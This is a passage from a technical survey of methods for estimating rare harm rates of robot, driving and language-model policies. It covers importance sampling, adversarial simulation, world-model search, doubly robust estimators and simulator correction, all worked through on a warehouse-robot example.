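where $c$ is a kind of scene, $\hat P(c)$ is how often the simulator produces it, and $\hat h(c)$ is the simulated chance that the policy then causes harm. If the programmers leave out people, the new warehouse robot's rate is zero. If they give the floor too much grip, a swerve might injure someone with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, which halves the estimate to 0.0005. And if the evaluator tests the robot on 1,000 hand-picked scenes, 100 of them with a person, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, ten times too high. Leaving out the dangerous scenes lowers the estimate, but wrong physics and an unrepresentative choice of scenes can push it either way.

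Even a careful simulator has such gaps. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built simulated motorway traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan, and its speeds and distances between cars closely matched the recordings. But they used only recordings from dry roads in daylight. The surrounding cars also never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a real car can manage on a dry road, so they never make a full emergency stop. A close match in ordinary driving can't show how much the missing emergency stops change the crash rate.

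### Making failures common

An evaluator can get more harmful runs by choosing dangerous scenes on purpose. Suppose a person stands in the warehouse robot's path in half of all test runs instead of 1%. The new policy then injures someone in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of runs, so 10,000 runs contain about 500 injuries instead of 10. To recover the true rate, the evaluator gives each run an importance weight, as with a log, except that the weight now compares two environments instead of two policies:

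$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h_i$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often starting scene $x$ occurs in use, $Q(x)$ is how often the search chooses it, and $h_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in harm. Each run with a person has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is 500 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.001. Plain testing would need more than 500,000 runs to match this estimate's typical error of about 4%.

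The figure of 1% has to come from outside the search, and any error in it carries over to the estimate. Weights also can't make up for scenes the search never tries. An evaluator who put a person in every run would learn nothing about harm in empty aisles.

Targeted sampling also deliberately causes many failures. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that this may be unacceptable where failures do real harm, so the method is mostly suited to simulators.

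### Learning from weaker versions of the system

In the warehouse, anyone can see which scenes are dangerous. To find dangerous starting positions for a simulated humanoid, and dangerous tracks for a simulated car that occasionally hit a wall, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained it on runs stored earlier in the agents' training, when weaker versions failed more often.

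To find a failure, they drew a batch of random starts and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate a rate, they chose starts with probability

$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure. The square root comes from minimising the variance, which depends on the sum of $P(x)^2 f(x)/Q(x)$ over all starts. A start that is 100 times as dangerous as another therefore gets 10 times as many tests, relative to how often it occurs.

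| Task | Episodes with random starts | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a car crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Find a humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The finding rows give medians over five agents, and the estimation rows give the number of episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. Estimation benefits much less than finding because a search can end at the first failure, whereas a rate estimate has to account for every kind of failure in the right proportion.

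The predictor only has to get relative risks right, since overstating every risk by a factor of 100 wouldn't change the choice of starts. If it underrates one kind of start relative to the others, the evaluator will seldom test that kind and will usually report too low a rate. Uesato and colleagues assume that the finished agent fails in much the same way as its weaker versions. Those versions tend to make the predictor overestimate risk, which gives some protection, but the evaluator could still miss a new way of failing that the finished agent has learned.

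They also tried a simpler use of stored experience, re-running the finished agent from every start that had made an earlier version fail. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for the median humanoid. It found none for one of the five humanoids, which had learned to handle those starts but not all others. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the stored starts could occur in the test, and the car passed all of them. An evaluator who used only this method would have wrongly concluded that the car and that humanoid never failed.

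### Traffic that is occasionally hostile

A starting scene doesn't determine everything in traffic, because other drivers keep making decisions. Changing all of those decisions would produce a weight with hundreds of factors, which would be as uneven as the weights of long logged trajectories. Feng and colleagues change only a few. At each second, they score every possible move by a nearby car:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{a human driver makes the move}) \times P(\text{the move leads to a crash})$$

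The car with the highest total score then draws its move from an even mix of the natural probabilities and probabilities proportional to the scores, while all the other cars drive naturally. The search changes about six moves per mile, fewer than 2% of the moves made near the tested car. Because the natural probabilities make up half the mix, each changed move can multiply the weight by at most 2.

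The tests covered two simulated driving systems over stretches of 400 metres. The second system crashed in 4.6% of stretches in the hostile traffic, compared with about one in 6 million in natural traffic. Estimating its crash rate to the same precision took 23,200 tests with the hostile traffic instead of 141 million with natural traffic, about 6,000 times fewer. For the first system, it took 87,400 instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. These ratios are uncertain, since repeated trials of the second system took only 2,270 to 9,400 tests on average, depending on the natural share. The weighted rates of all five types of crash agreed with those from natural traffic, which is stronger evidence than agreement on the total crash rate alone.

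Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, but this means only that they match the simulator's natural traffic, which also lacks the emergency stops. They also compare the first system's 513,000 simulated miles per crash with 479,000 real miles for human drivers on US highways, and conclude that the two are similarly safe. Any danger the simulator leaves out makes the system look safer in that comparison.

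### Where to spend a fixed budget

An evaluator who can restart a run from any situation doesn't have to choose whole trajectories. Bourigault and colleagues ask which situations and actions to sample, and how often, to estimate a tail average as accurately as possible from a fixed number of samples. Write $\sigma_g$ for how much a single observation of situation and action $g$ typically changes the estimate, and $n_g$ for the number of such observations. For large samples,

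$$\text{squared error} \approx \sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}, \qquad \text{which is smallest when } n_g \propto \sigma_g$$

Suppose the warehouse evaluator knows how the new policy chooses its actions, but not how often people appear or how often a swerve injures them. Observing whether a person appears has a typical effect of 0.1 × 0.0995 = 0.00995 on the estimated injury rate, where 0.1 is the chance of injury when a person is present. Observing a swerve near a person has a typical effect of 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. The evaluator should therefore use five sixths of the observations to measure how often people appear, although the swerves look more important. With 10,000 observations divided this way, the typical error is 12%, compared with 32% for 10,000 complete runs.

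These effects aren't known in advance, so the paper's method, *Tail-Influence Sampling*, starts with a pilot. It samples every situation and action equally, fits a table of outcomes, and uses the table to calculate how much each observation would change the tail average. It then allocates most of the remaining samples in proportion to those effects and divides the rest equally, so that every situation and action still gets some. In a simulated walk along a slippery cliff, its squared error was 41% lower than when sampling situations by how often they occur, and 76% lower than when using complete runs with the same number of steps.

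The pilot is also the method's weak point, because it can miss harm. If it includes 10 swerves near a person, there is an 11% chance that none causes an injury, and the method would then treat swerves as unimportant. A pilot of 100 tries has a 90% chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 tries, which would lead to the same mistake. In tests where language models repeatedly reviewed their answers to multiple-choice questions, the method did worse than equal sampling for two of six models. A safer version, which averages its allocation with one based on how often each situation occurs, had 6–9% of the squared error of equal sampling.

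For very rare harm, though, focusing on the tail doesn't help, because the tail average rises and falls with the ordinary average. An allocation designed for the ordinary average is just as good and easier to learn. Bourigault and colleagues found this with financial questions that the models seldom got wrong, where an allocation based partly on the ordinary average clearly beat the tail-based one in 15 of 16 comparisons.

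### Searching inside a learned model

Evaluators can also search for failures in imagined video. Many video world models turn random noise into a video, and once the robot's actions are fixed, the noise alone determines which future appears. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for noise that produces a failure. A vision-language model rates how clearly each video shows a described event, such as coffee beans spilling from a bag. The method then adjusts the noise in 10 or 20 successive steps to raise the rating, while keeping the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise.

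They tested this on 100 robot runs that had really failed. Steered videos showed the failure in 94% of cases, versus 54% without steering. Because all of these runs were failures, the test doesn't measure how often steering produces a false failure for a safe run. A separate test with a simple simulated car did measure these false alarms, which were frequent when the noise could take any form and far less frequent when the method kept it close to ordinary noise.

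Steering can't reveal a danger that the model has never learned. When Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model trained without collisions toward a collision, it couldn't produce one. Its videos matched the requested collision less well than random videos from a version trained on collisions. Finding no collisions in the first model would therefore be almost no evidence that the car is safe. Seo and colleagues call an outcome "plausible" if the model supports it, which doesn't guarantee that the outcome is physically possible.

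A search of the warehouse model that leaves out the person can succeed in finding injuries and still mislead. Under the new policy, the robot swerves near a person in 0.5% of runs and in an empty aisle in 1.98%, and the model assigns both kinds of swerve an injury probability of 0.002. About 80% of the simulated injuries (1.98/2.48) therefore occur in empty aisles, where there is nobody to injure. The other 20% come from swerves near a person, which are really 100 times as dangerous as the model predicts.

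Importance weights can turn a search inside the model into a very precise estimate of the model's own injury rate, but that rate is still 20 times too low. Steered videos don't provide even an estimate of the model's rate, because the method selects noise that produces the result it is looking for. A failure found this way could be common or one in a billion.

The evaluator therefore has to check an imagined failure by recreating its starting situation in a trusted simulator, or in the real warehouse with a dummy, and repeating the robot's actions. One repeat isn't enough, because a swerve near a person causes an injury with probability 0.2. Even if the danger is real, a single repeat ends safely 80% of the time. With 20 repeats, the chance that all end safely is about 1%. Failures in simulated tool use need the same check, because human reviewers judged nearly a third of those found in ToolEmu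 to be unrealistic.

### Rare replies from language models

An evaluator can sample replies directly from a language model's real policy, but harm may still be rare because few queries lead to it or because the model seldom replies harmfully to any one query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries.

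Angell and colleagues measure such rates with fewer samples by sampling replies from a less safe variant of the model, which they make by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. This ratio is a product of one factor per token, so the weights would quickly become uneven across replies if the variant wrote every token. Instead, the variant can write only the opening of a reply and the original model the rest, which makes all the later factors 1.

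The method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling and produced matching estimates. It can estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas plain sampling of 500 replies would find no harmful reply 95% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates because the reference estimates came from 10,000 plainly sampled replies per question. At a rate of one in 10,000, that sample would contain only one harmful reply on average, so it can't confirm the method's estimates of less than one in a million.

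The main assumption is that the variant produces every kind of harmful reply that the original does, and often enough for the sample to include it. Suppose the original gives dangerous instructions bluntly in one reply per million and hides them in a story in ten per million. If the variant almost always gives them bluntly, a sample of 1,000 replies will probably contain only blunt instructions. The estimate will then be about one per million, when the true rate is 11 per million. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader.

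Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and keep it closer to the original when the effective sample size falls. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. The team used simple events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, so that they could verify the true probabilities. On GPT-2, a small, older model, the 95th-percentile error still averaged a factor of 16 with 128 samples per estimate. That is remarkable for such rare events, but too imprecise to compare two similar models.

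In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate rare harm without an unsafe variant. They pause the original model partway through many replies and group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy replies from the small dangerous groups, drop some from the large harmless ones, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight.

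Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished replies look dangerous. The evaluator replaces them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of the copies end in harm and no other replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but the gain in precision depends on danger being visible early. The 98 that looked harmless now share 50 places, so a harmful reply from that group has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. That is 49 times the weight of a copy from the dangerous group, so a few such replies would dominate the estimate.

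### Extrapolating from less safe models and smaller tests

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare event that the evaluator has never observed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), extrapolating from a model's internal activations beat random sampling, but importance sampling usually did better.

A newer method estimates how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from blends of the model with a less safe variant. It blends the two models' scores for each possible next token and measures how often the blend complies. Suppose the blend complies in 10% of replies when the original model's share is 0.6, 1% at 0.7, and 0.1% at 0.8. Each increase of 0.1 cut the rate tenfold, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line to a share of 1 gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

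In 2026 tests on the small model Qwen 3 4B, interpolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies at separating requests the model had obeyed at least once in 100,000 replies from those it had never obeyed. These tests measured ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated rates. The method also assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the original model. If the original has a safeguard that only takes effect when the original's share is above 0.8, the estimate will be too high.

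Goodfire's *model diff amplification* compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the change, which can bring out a one-in-a-million behaviour in far fewer samples. This helps find unwanted effects of training, but it doesn't give their rate in the unamplified model.

The remaining difficulty is the rare query. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful reply, then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment. Write $Q(n)$ for the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They assume that, for large $n$,

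$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit $C$ and $k$ to those ten queries. If the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 queries has a probability of 0.0001 and the most dangerous has 0.01, the base-10 logarithm halves from −4 to −2 as queries become ten times rarer. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then 0.1, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 0.32.

When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In their tests of forecasting the risk from the worst query, the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. For most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

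The forecast requires deployment queries to resemble the test queries, and the ten highest probabilities to represent the rest of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method normally overestimates the risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the test misses a small group of very dangerous queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual phrasing that produces a harmful reply half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest probabilities would not reflect them. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten.

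A question's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. They then used 30% of all the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new questions would probably be harder.

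## Combining stored data, model rollouts and real tests

Several methods combine the real injuries recorded in a log with a model's predictions for the new policy, and some add a few real tests. They take different parts of the estimate from each source, so they can correct different errors.

### Adding the model's errors on the log

The doubly robust estimator takes the model's prediction for the new policy and adds the importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the log. For runs with a single decision,

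$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(h_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the model's predicted chance of harm after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average of those predictions over the actions the new policy might take.

The pooled warehouse model, which leaves out the person, is a good test. It predicts an injury probability of 0.002 for every swerve and puts the new policy's injury rate at 0.0000496. On the log, its errors are:

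| Recorded runs | Number | Weight | Outcome minus prediction | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, swerve, injury | 4 | 25 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| Person, swerve, no injury | 16 | 25 | −0.002 | −0.8 |
| Nobody there, swerve | 1,980 | 1 | −0.002 | −3.96 |
| No swerve | 98,000 | 0.51 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the total of 95.04 by the 100,000 runs gives a correction of 0.0009504. Adding this to the model's estimate of 0.0000496 gives 0.001, the true rate. The model's estimate was about 20 times too low, and the correction removed all of the bias.

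It barely reduced the uncertainty, because nearly all of the correction comes from four injuries. If the log had contained three, the same calculation would give 0.00075, and with none it would give zero, as plain reweighting would. The typical error is still about 0.0005. A perfect model would lower it only to 0.00045, the same error as the table of counts gives.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to runs with many decisions. Working backwards from the last step, the estimate from step $t$ onward is

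$$\hat G_t = \hat V(s_t) + w_t\big(h_t + \hat G_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $w_t$ is the ratio of action probabilities at that step alone. If the model predicts well, the bracket is small, so a large weight multiplies a small number. Jiang and Li also prove that when the evaluator assumes nothing about the environment's structure, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than this one with a perfect model. The noise from the environment's own chance events is part of the problem.

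A bad model can make the estimate noisier. If the model put the injury risk of a swerve near a person at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the estimate would still be right on average, but its typical error would rise to 0.00063.

The name "doubly robust" refers to cases where the evaluator must estimate the weights as well as the model. With a large log, the estimate is then correct if either the weights or the model is correct. Suppose the evaluator wrongly estimates that the old robot swerved in 4% of its encounters with people, which halves the weight of each injury to 12.5. Plain reweighting then gives 0.0005. With a correct model, the doubly robust estimate is still 0.001, because the model's errors average zero whatever their weight. With the pooled model, the weights and the model are both wrong, and the estimate is again about 0.0005.

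The evaluator also has to use separate runs to fit the model and to compute the correction. A network large enough to memorise the log would make no errors on it, so the correction would be zero and the model's bias would remain. Jiang and Li therefore fit the model on one half of the log, correct it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each half of the warehouse log contains only two injuries on average.

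A doubly robust estimate cannot correct the model's predictions for actions missing from the log. If the old robot had never swerved near a person, and a model based on trials with a dummy predicted a rate of 0.0015, the doubly robust estimate would also be 0.0015. It would look like a corrected figure, although no recorded run had tested what happens when the robot swerves near a person.

In Jiang and Li's tests, the method beat weighting for all four candidate policies in a 100-step task where a car has to climb out of a valley. In a sailing task, weighting with normalised weights did as well as the method for two of the four. These tests measured average reward. Huang and colleagues apply the same correction to the whole distribution of outcomes and calculate the tail average from it. In a cliff walk and a simulated diabetes treatment, both 200 steps long, the corrected estimates had lower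 errors than weighting alone. The uncorrected model was sometimes better when the log was very short, but it estimated the best outcomes well and the worst ones poorly, and estimating harm depends on the worst ones.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval. It averages the results of generated trajectories, then corrects that average with reweighted real ones. Its intervals covered the true value in tests on stock control, robot control and medical treatment. But the coverage guarantee holds only for large samples or up to a small margin, and a large log can still contain few injuries. Half of the warehouse log has a 14% chance of containing no injuries, in which case an interval based on the spread of the errors in that half would be far too narrow.

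### Restarting from stored situations

Another method takes dangerous situations from the log and simulates what follows. Waymo did this for the seconds after its operators took over driving, and OpenAI's deployment simulation does something similar with past conversations.

The warehouse log contains 1,000 encounters with a person in 100,000 runs. Suppose the evaluator loads each one into a simulator and runs the new policy from there ten times. A faithful simulator produces about 1,000 injuries in these 10,000 runs, so

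$$\hat p = \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.001$$

The typical error is about 4.4%, compared with 50% for the reweighted log. Chance variation in the number of recorded encounters contributes 3.2%, and the simulated runs contribute 3%. More simulated runs would reduce only the 3%.

This precision comes from replacing the four recorded injuries with the simulator's predictions, so the result is only as accurate as the simulator. The pooled model gives an injury in 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.1% of restarts, which makes the estimate 0.00001. That is a hundred times too low, and worse than the model's estimate from complete runs, which was raised by some false injuries in empty aisles. The estimate would also vary very little if the evaluator repeated it.

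The evaluator can still detect the fault by comparing the model's predictions with the recorded injuries. If the evaluator restarts the *old* policy from the same 1,000 encounters, the pooled model predicts 0.04 injuries, but the log contains 4.

The stored situations also come from the old policy's driving. If the new robot takes a shortcut through a busy packing area and meets people in 2% of its runs, the true rate is 0.002, twice the estimate. The evaluator can partly correct this by giving each stored encounter the importance weight of the actions that led to it, but those weights become uneven when many actions precede the encounter.

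Counting the same encounter more than once also inflates the estimate. A recording might contain five frames between when the person appears and when the robot passes. An evaluator who restarts from all five and adds up the injuries gets 0.005, because this counts each encounter five times. Using one restart point per encounter, such as the first frame in which the person is visible, avoids this.

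### Short rollouts from many stored situations

When the simulator is a learned model, its errors build up with every step, which is a reason to keep the restarted runs short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made this a standard method for training policies. The method draws a situation at random from the replay buffer, runs the current policy in the learned model for $k$ steps, and trains the policy on the result. Repeating this produces many short *branched rollouts* instead of a few long ones.

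*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the stored situations as anchors, since the model only has to be right for a short time around situations that really occurred. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the model was also trained on these situations. Each rollout therefore starts where the model is likely to be accurate, but may drift away from there as it gets longer.

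Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real result can fall short of the one from branched rollouts:

$$2r_{\max}\Big[\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{the old policy acted first}} + \underbrace{\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{model error}}\Big]$$

In this formula, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The policies' action probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon_\pi$, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error in the situations the *new* policy reaches. A longer rollout reduces the part due to the old policy and increases the part due to the model.

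The formula shows the trade-off, but its error bound is too loose to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_m = 0.05$, the best rollout length is about 70 steps, and the bound is then 17 times the largest possible total reward. If the evaluator knows the model's error only on the old policy's data, Janner and colleagues' corresponding bound is tightest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model.

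The method worked well for training. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard method without a model did after 3 million. On a hopping robot, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to use but trained worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate. The models tended to underestimate real reward, whereas Berger and colleagues found that longer rollouts of latent models were too optimistic.

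This recipe has two problems when used to estimate rare harm. A rollout of $k$ steps misses any harm that takes more than $k$ steps to develop. During training, a second network estimates what comes after the rollout, but a network that estimates later harm would have to learn from the same few injuries. Drawing situations uniformly is also wasteful. If each warehouse run has 100 steps and an encounter lasts 3 of them, 10,000 uniform draws contain about three steps with a person nearby. Targeted sampling with importance weights avoids this waste.

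### Re-running a record with the same luck

A restarted simulation draws new chance events, so its outcome can differ even when the new policy does exactly what the old one did. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, infer which chance events could have produced the record, hold those fixed, and change only the policy. The re-run then departs from the record only after the two policies act differently. Traffic replay fixes what other drivers did, whereas this method would fix only the chance part of how they respond. A driver who was slow to brake in the recording could be slow again in the re-run, but would still react to the new policy's actions.

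However, the record doesn't fully determine the luck involved. Suppose swerving injures 20% of the people in a robot's path and braking injures 10%. If the robot swerved and injured someone, the record and these rates don't determine whether braking would have injured that person too.

| Whom braking injures | Chance that braking would have injured this person | Injury rate of braking overall |
|---|---|---|
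| Only people whom swerving would also injure | 50% | 10% |
| People unrelated to those whom swerving injures | 10% | 10% |
| Only people whom swerving would spare | 0% | 10% |

No amount of data can settle which row is right, because nobody ever observes both actions in the same encounter. Oberst and Sontag choose between such possibilities with an assumption they call *counterfactual stability*. An outcome can change to another only if the new action raised the other's probability by a larger factor. Here braking multiplies the probability of injury by 0.5 and that of safety by 1.125, so an injury may turn into a safe run but never the reverse, which selects the first row. To apply the assumption to many possible outcomes, they generate each outcome as

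$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_j\,\big(\log p_j + g_j\big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$ and the $g_j$ are random numbers from a particular distribution. They sample values of $g_j$ that would have produced the recorded outcome, replace each $p_j$ with its value under the new action, and take the maximum again.

The last column of the table is the same in every row. Oberst and Sontag prove in general that the re-runs, averaged over all records, give the same result as new simulations from the same model. The method therefore can't improve an estimated harm rate by correcting the model, but it is useful for showing which recorded runs account for the estimate.

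Oberst and Sontag's example simulates patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recorded policy had access to each patient's blood sugar and diabetes status, and it treated patients effectively. They removed both variables from 1,000 records, fitted a model to the reduced records, and trained a new policy in that model. Importance weighting, ordinary model rollouts and the re-runs all predicted that the new policy would do better than the recorded one, but it did worse in the original simulator.

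A doubly robust estimate would probably have failed too, since the missing facts distort both the weights and the model. But the re-runs identified 10% of the records, in which the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because the three vital signs it was given were normal. A doctor who looked up that patient's full chart would notice the mistake, but comparing the three average estimates would not reveal it, because they agreed with one another.

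### Correcting a simulator with a few real tests

If the evaluator can run the new policy for real a few times, the correction no longer needs importance weights. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in a simulator with the same objects and starting positions. They then calculate

$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_j}_{\text{many simulated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i - G_i\big)}_{\text{average error in the real trials}}$$

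where $F$ is a real result and $G$ a simulated one.

Suppose a robot drops its parcel in 12% of a very large number of simulated runs. In 100 real trials it drops 20 parcels, and in simulated copies of those trials it drops 14. The difference is 6 percentage points, which is added to the 12% to give an estimate of 18%. Suppose also that the robot dropped the parcel in both the real trial and its simulated copy in 12 cases, only in the real trial in 8, and only in the copy in 2. The estimate's typical error is then 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4 for the real trials alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 166 real trials.

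This method can use a badly biased simulator, because the correction subtracts the simulator's average error. It adjusts only the average and leaves the individual predictions unchanged, unlike retraining the model on known failures, as CureWM does. The real trials must be a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will work, because trials chosen for being interesting measure the simulator's error only in those conditions.

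How much the simulator helps depends on how closely its result follows the real one from trial to trial. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by the best constant and show that the variance then falls to a fraction

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

of what $n$ real tests alone would give, where $k$ is the number of extra simulated runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. For a self-driving car's closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, the correlation was above 0.99, and 138 real drives were as informative as 807 would have been without the simulator. For a walking robot's speed errors the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by only 0.3%. On real robot arms, Badithela and colleagues saved 20–25% of the physical trials.

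Sometimes no matching pairs exist, for example because the real tests used an earlier version of the system. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the real result from a description of the scene, using whatever related data is available. They average its predictions over many scenes from the intended conditions, then correct that average with real tests held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%.

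All these gains are for averages of fairly common or continuous quantities. Similar gains are much harder to get for rare injuries. Suppose an evaluator runs real tests of the new warehouse robot and repeats every starting scene once in a simulator whose probabilities are all exactly right. The variance of the estimated injury rate falls by just 1%, because the real and simulated runs share only whether a person is in the path. The simulator samples separately whether the robot swerves and whether the swerve hurts anyone. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene increases the reduction to 10%, which is the most that any prediction from the starting scene can achieve.

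The perfect simulator would give 0.001 by itself, but the evaluator doesn't know that it is perfect. The correction depends on real injuries to show this, and a short test may not contain any. The *Sim2Val* paper therefore describes its method as one part of validation, and leaves the tail and known kinds of failure to separate tests.

### Ranking 45 policies with a model and a few audits

Choosing between two policies might take fewer real tests than measuring each one, because errors that a model makes for both policies cancel in the comparison. Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two simulated tasks, running and walking. For each task they used 45 policies, taken from five stages of training in three runs of each of three algorithms. They ran each policy for 128 rollouts of 500 steps in a learned model and for 50 episodes in the original physics simulator, which stood in for reality.

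The model ranked the policies well. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking. Ignoring ties, the model ordered about 98% of pairs correctly for running and about 90% for walking. But its absolute scores were wrong. The best walking policy scored 171 in the original simulator, while no policy scored above 136.5 in the model.

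Ariq and Ahmad then used several methods to try to choose the best policy from groups of 8 to 32. The table shows how far the chosen policy fell short of the best one, on a normalised scale.

| Basis for the choice | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator fitted to stored data | 0.189 | 0.131 |
| Model rollouts alone | 0.0004 | 0.069 |
| Model rollouts and eight audits | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| Real episodes alone, same number | 0.0014 | 0.012 |

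Choosing by model rollouts worked better than choosing by the estimator fitted to stored data, which predicts later reward directly from recorded steps. For walking, the model's shortfall grew from 0.047 in groups of 8 to 0.083 in groups of 32, as expected when choosing among more candidates. The shortfall didn't grow for running, where the model was nearly always right.

An audit here means running two policies for real from the same starting conditions and comparing the model's errors for them. The method, called RAVEL, adds the average difference between those errors to the gap that the model predicted. If a difficult start makes the model too optimistic about both policies by similar amounts, the difference varies little, and a few audits are enough:

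$$\mathrm{Var}(D_1 - D_2) = \mathrm{Var}(D_1) + \mathrm{Var}(D_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D_1, D_2)$$

where $D$ is the real result minus the predicted one. But the correlation between the two policies' errors was only 0.007 for running and 0.090 for walking. Matching the starts lowered the standard deviation by 2.5% in one task and raised it by 1.9% in the other. The policies start in the same place but soon reach different situations, where the model makes different mistakes. For walking, the correlation was 0.164 between policies that visited the most similar situations and 0.024 between those that visited the least similar.

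So the model's errors largely cancelled on average, which made the rankings good, but they didn't cancel from one episode to the next, as they had to for the audits to work well. With eight audits per comparison, or 64 real episodes in all, RAVEL could certify its choice in 13.2% of cases for running and in none for walking. These low rates are partly due to very cautious intervals, which covered the true differences more than 99.7% of the time. For eight policies and a 5% risk of error, the margin after eight audits is 1.6 times the largest error difference the formula allows for. Reducing it to half that difference would take about 100 audits.

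The audits improved the choice in the walking task even without a certificate. RAVEL did better than real episodes alone when it used two or four audits, but worse when it used eight. Ariq and Ahmad had aimed to halve the number of real episodes, and missed that target in both tasks.

The study measured average return, and a model that ranks policies well by average return can still rank them badly by harm. Suppose a warehouse robot scores 1 for each safe run and 0 for a run with an injury. The old policy averages 0.99996 and the new one 0.999, so the new policy causes injuries 25 times as often. If the new policy also works 1% faster and its score rises by 1% as a result, a model that ranks average scores perfectly will put it first. Fifty real episodes with the new policy would have only a 5% chance of including an injury, so they would rarely reveal the problem.

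## Checking a source before trusting its estimate, and reporting it

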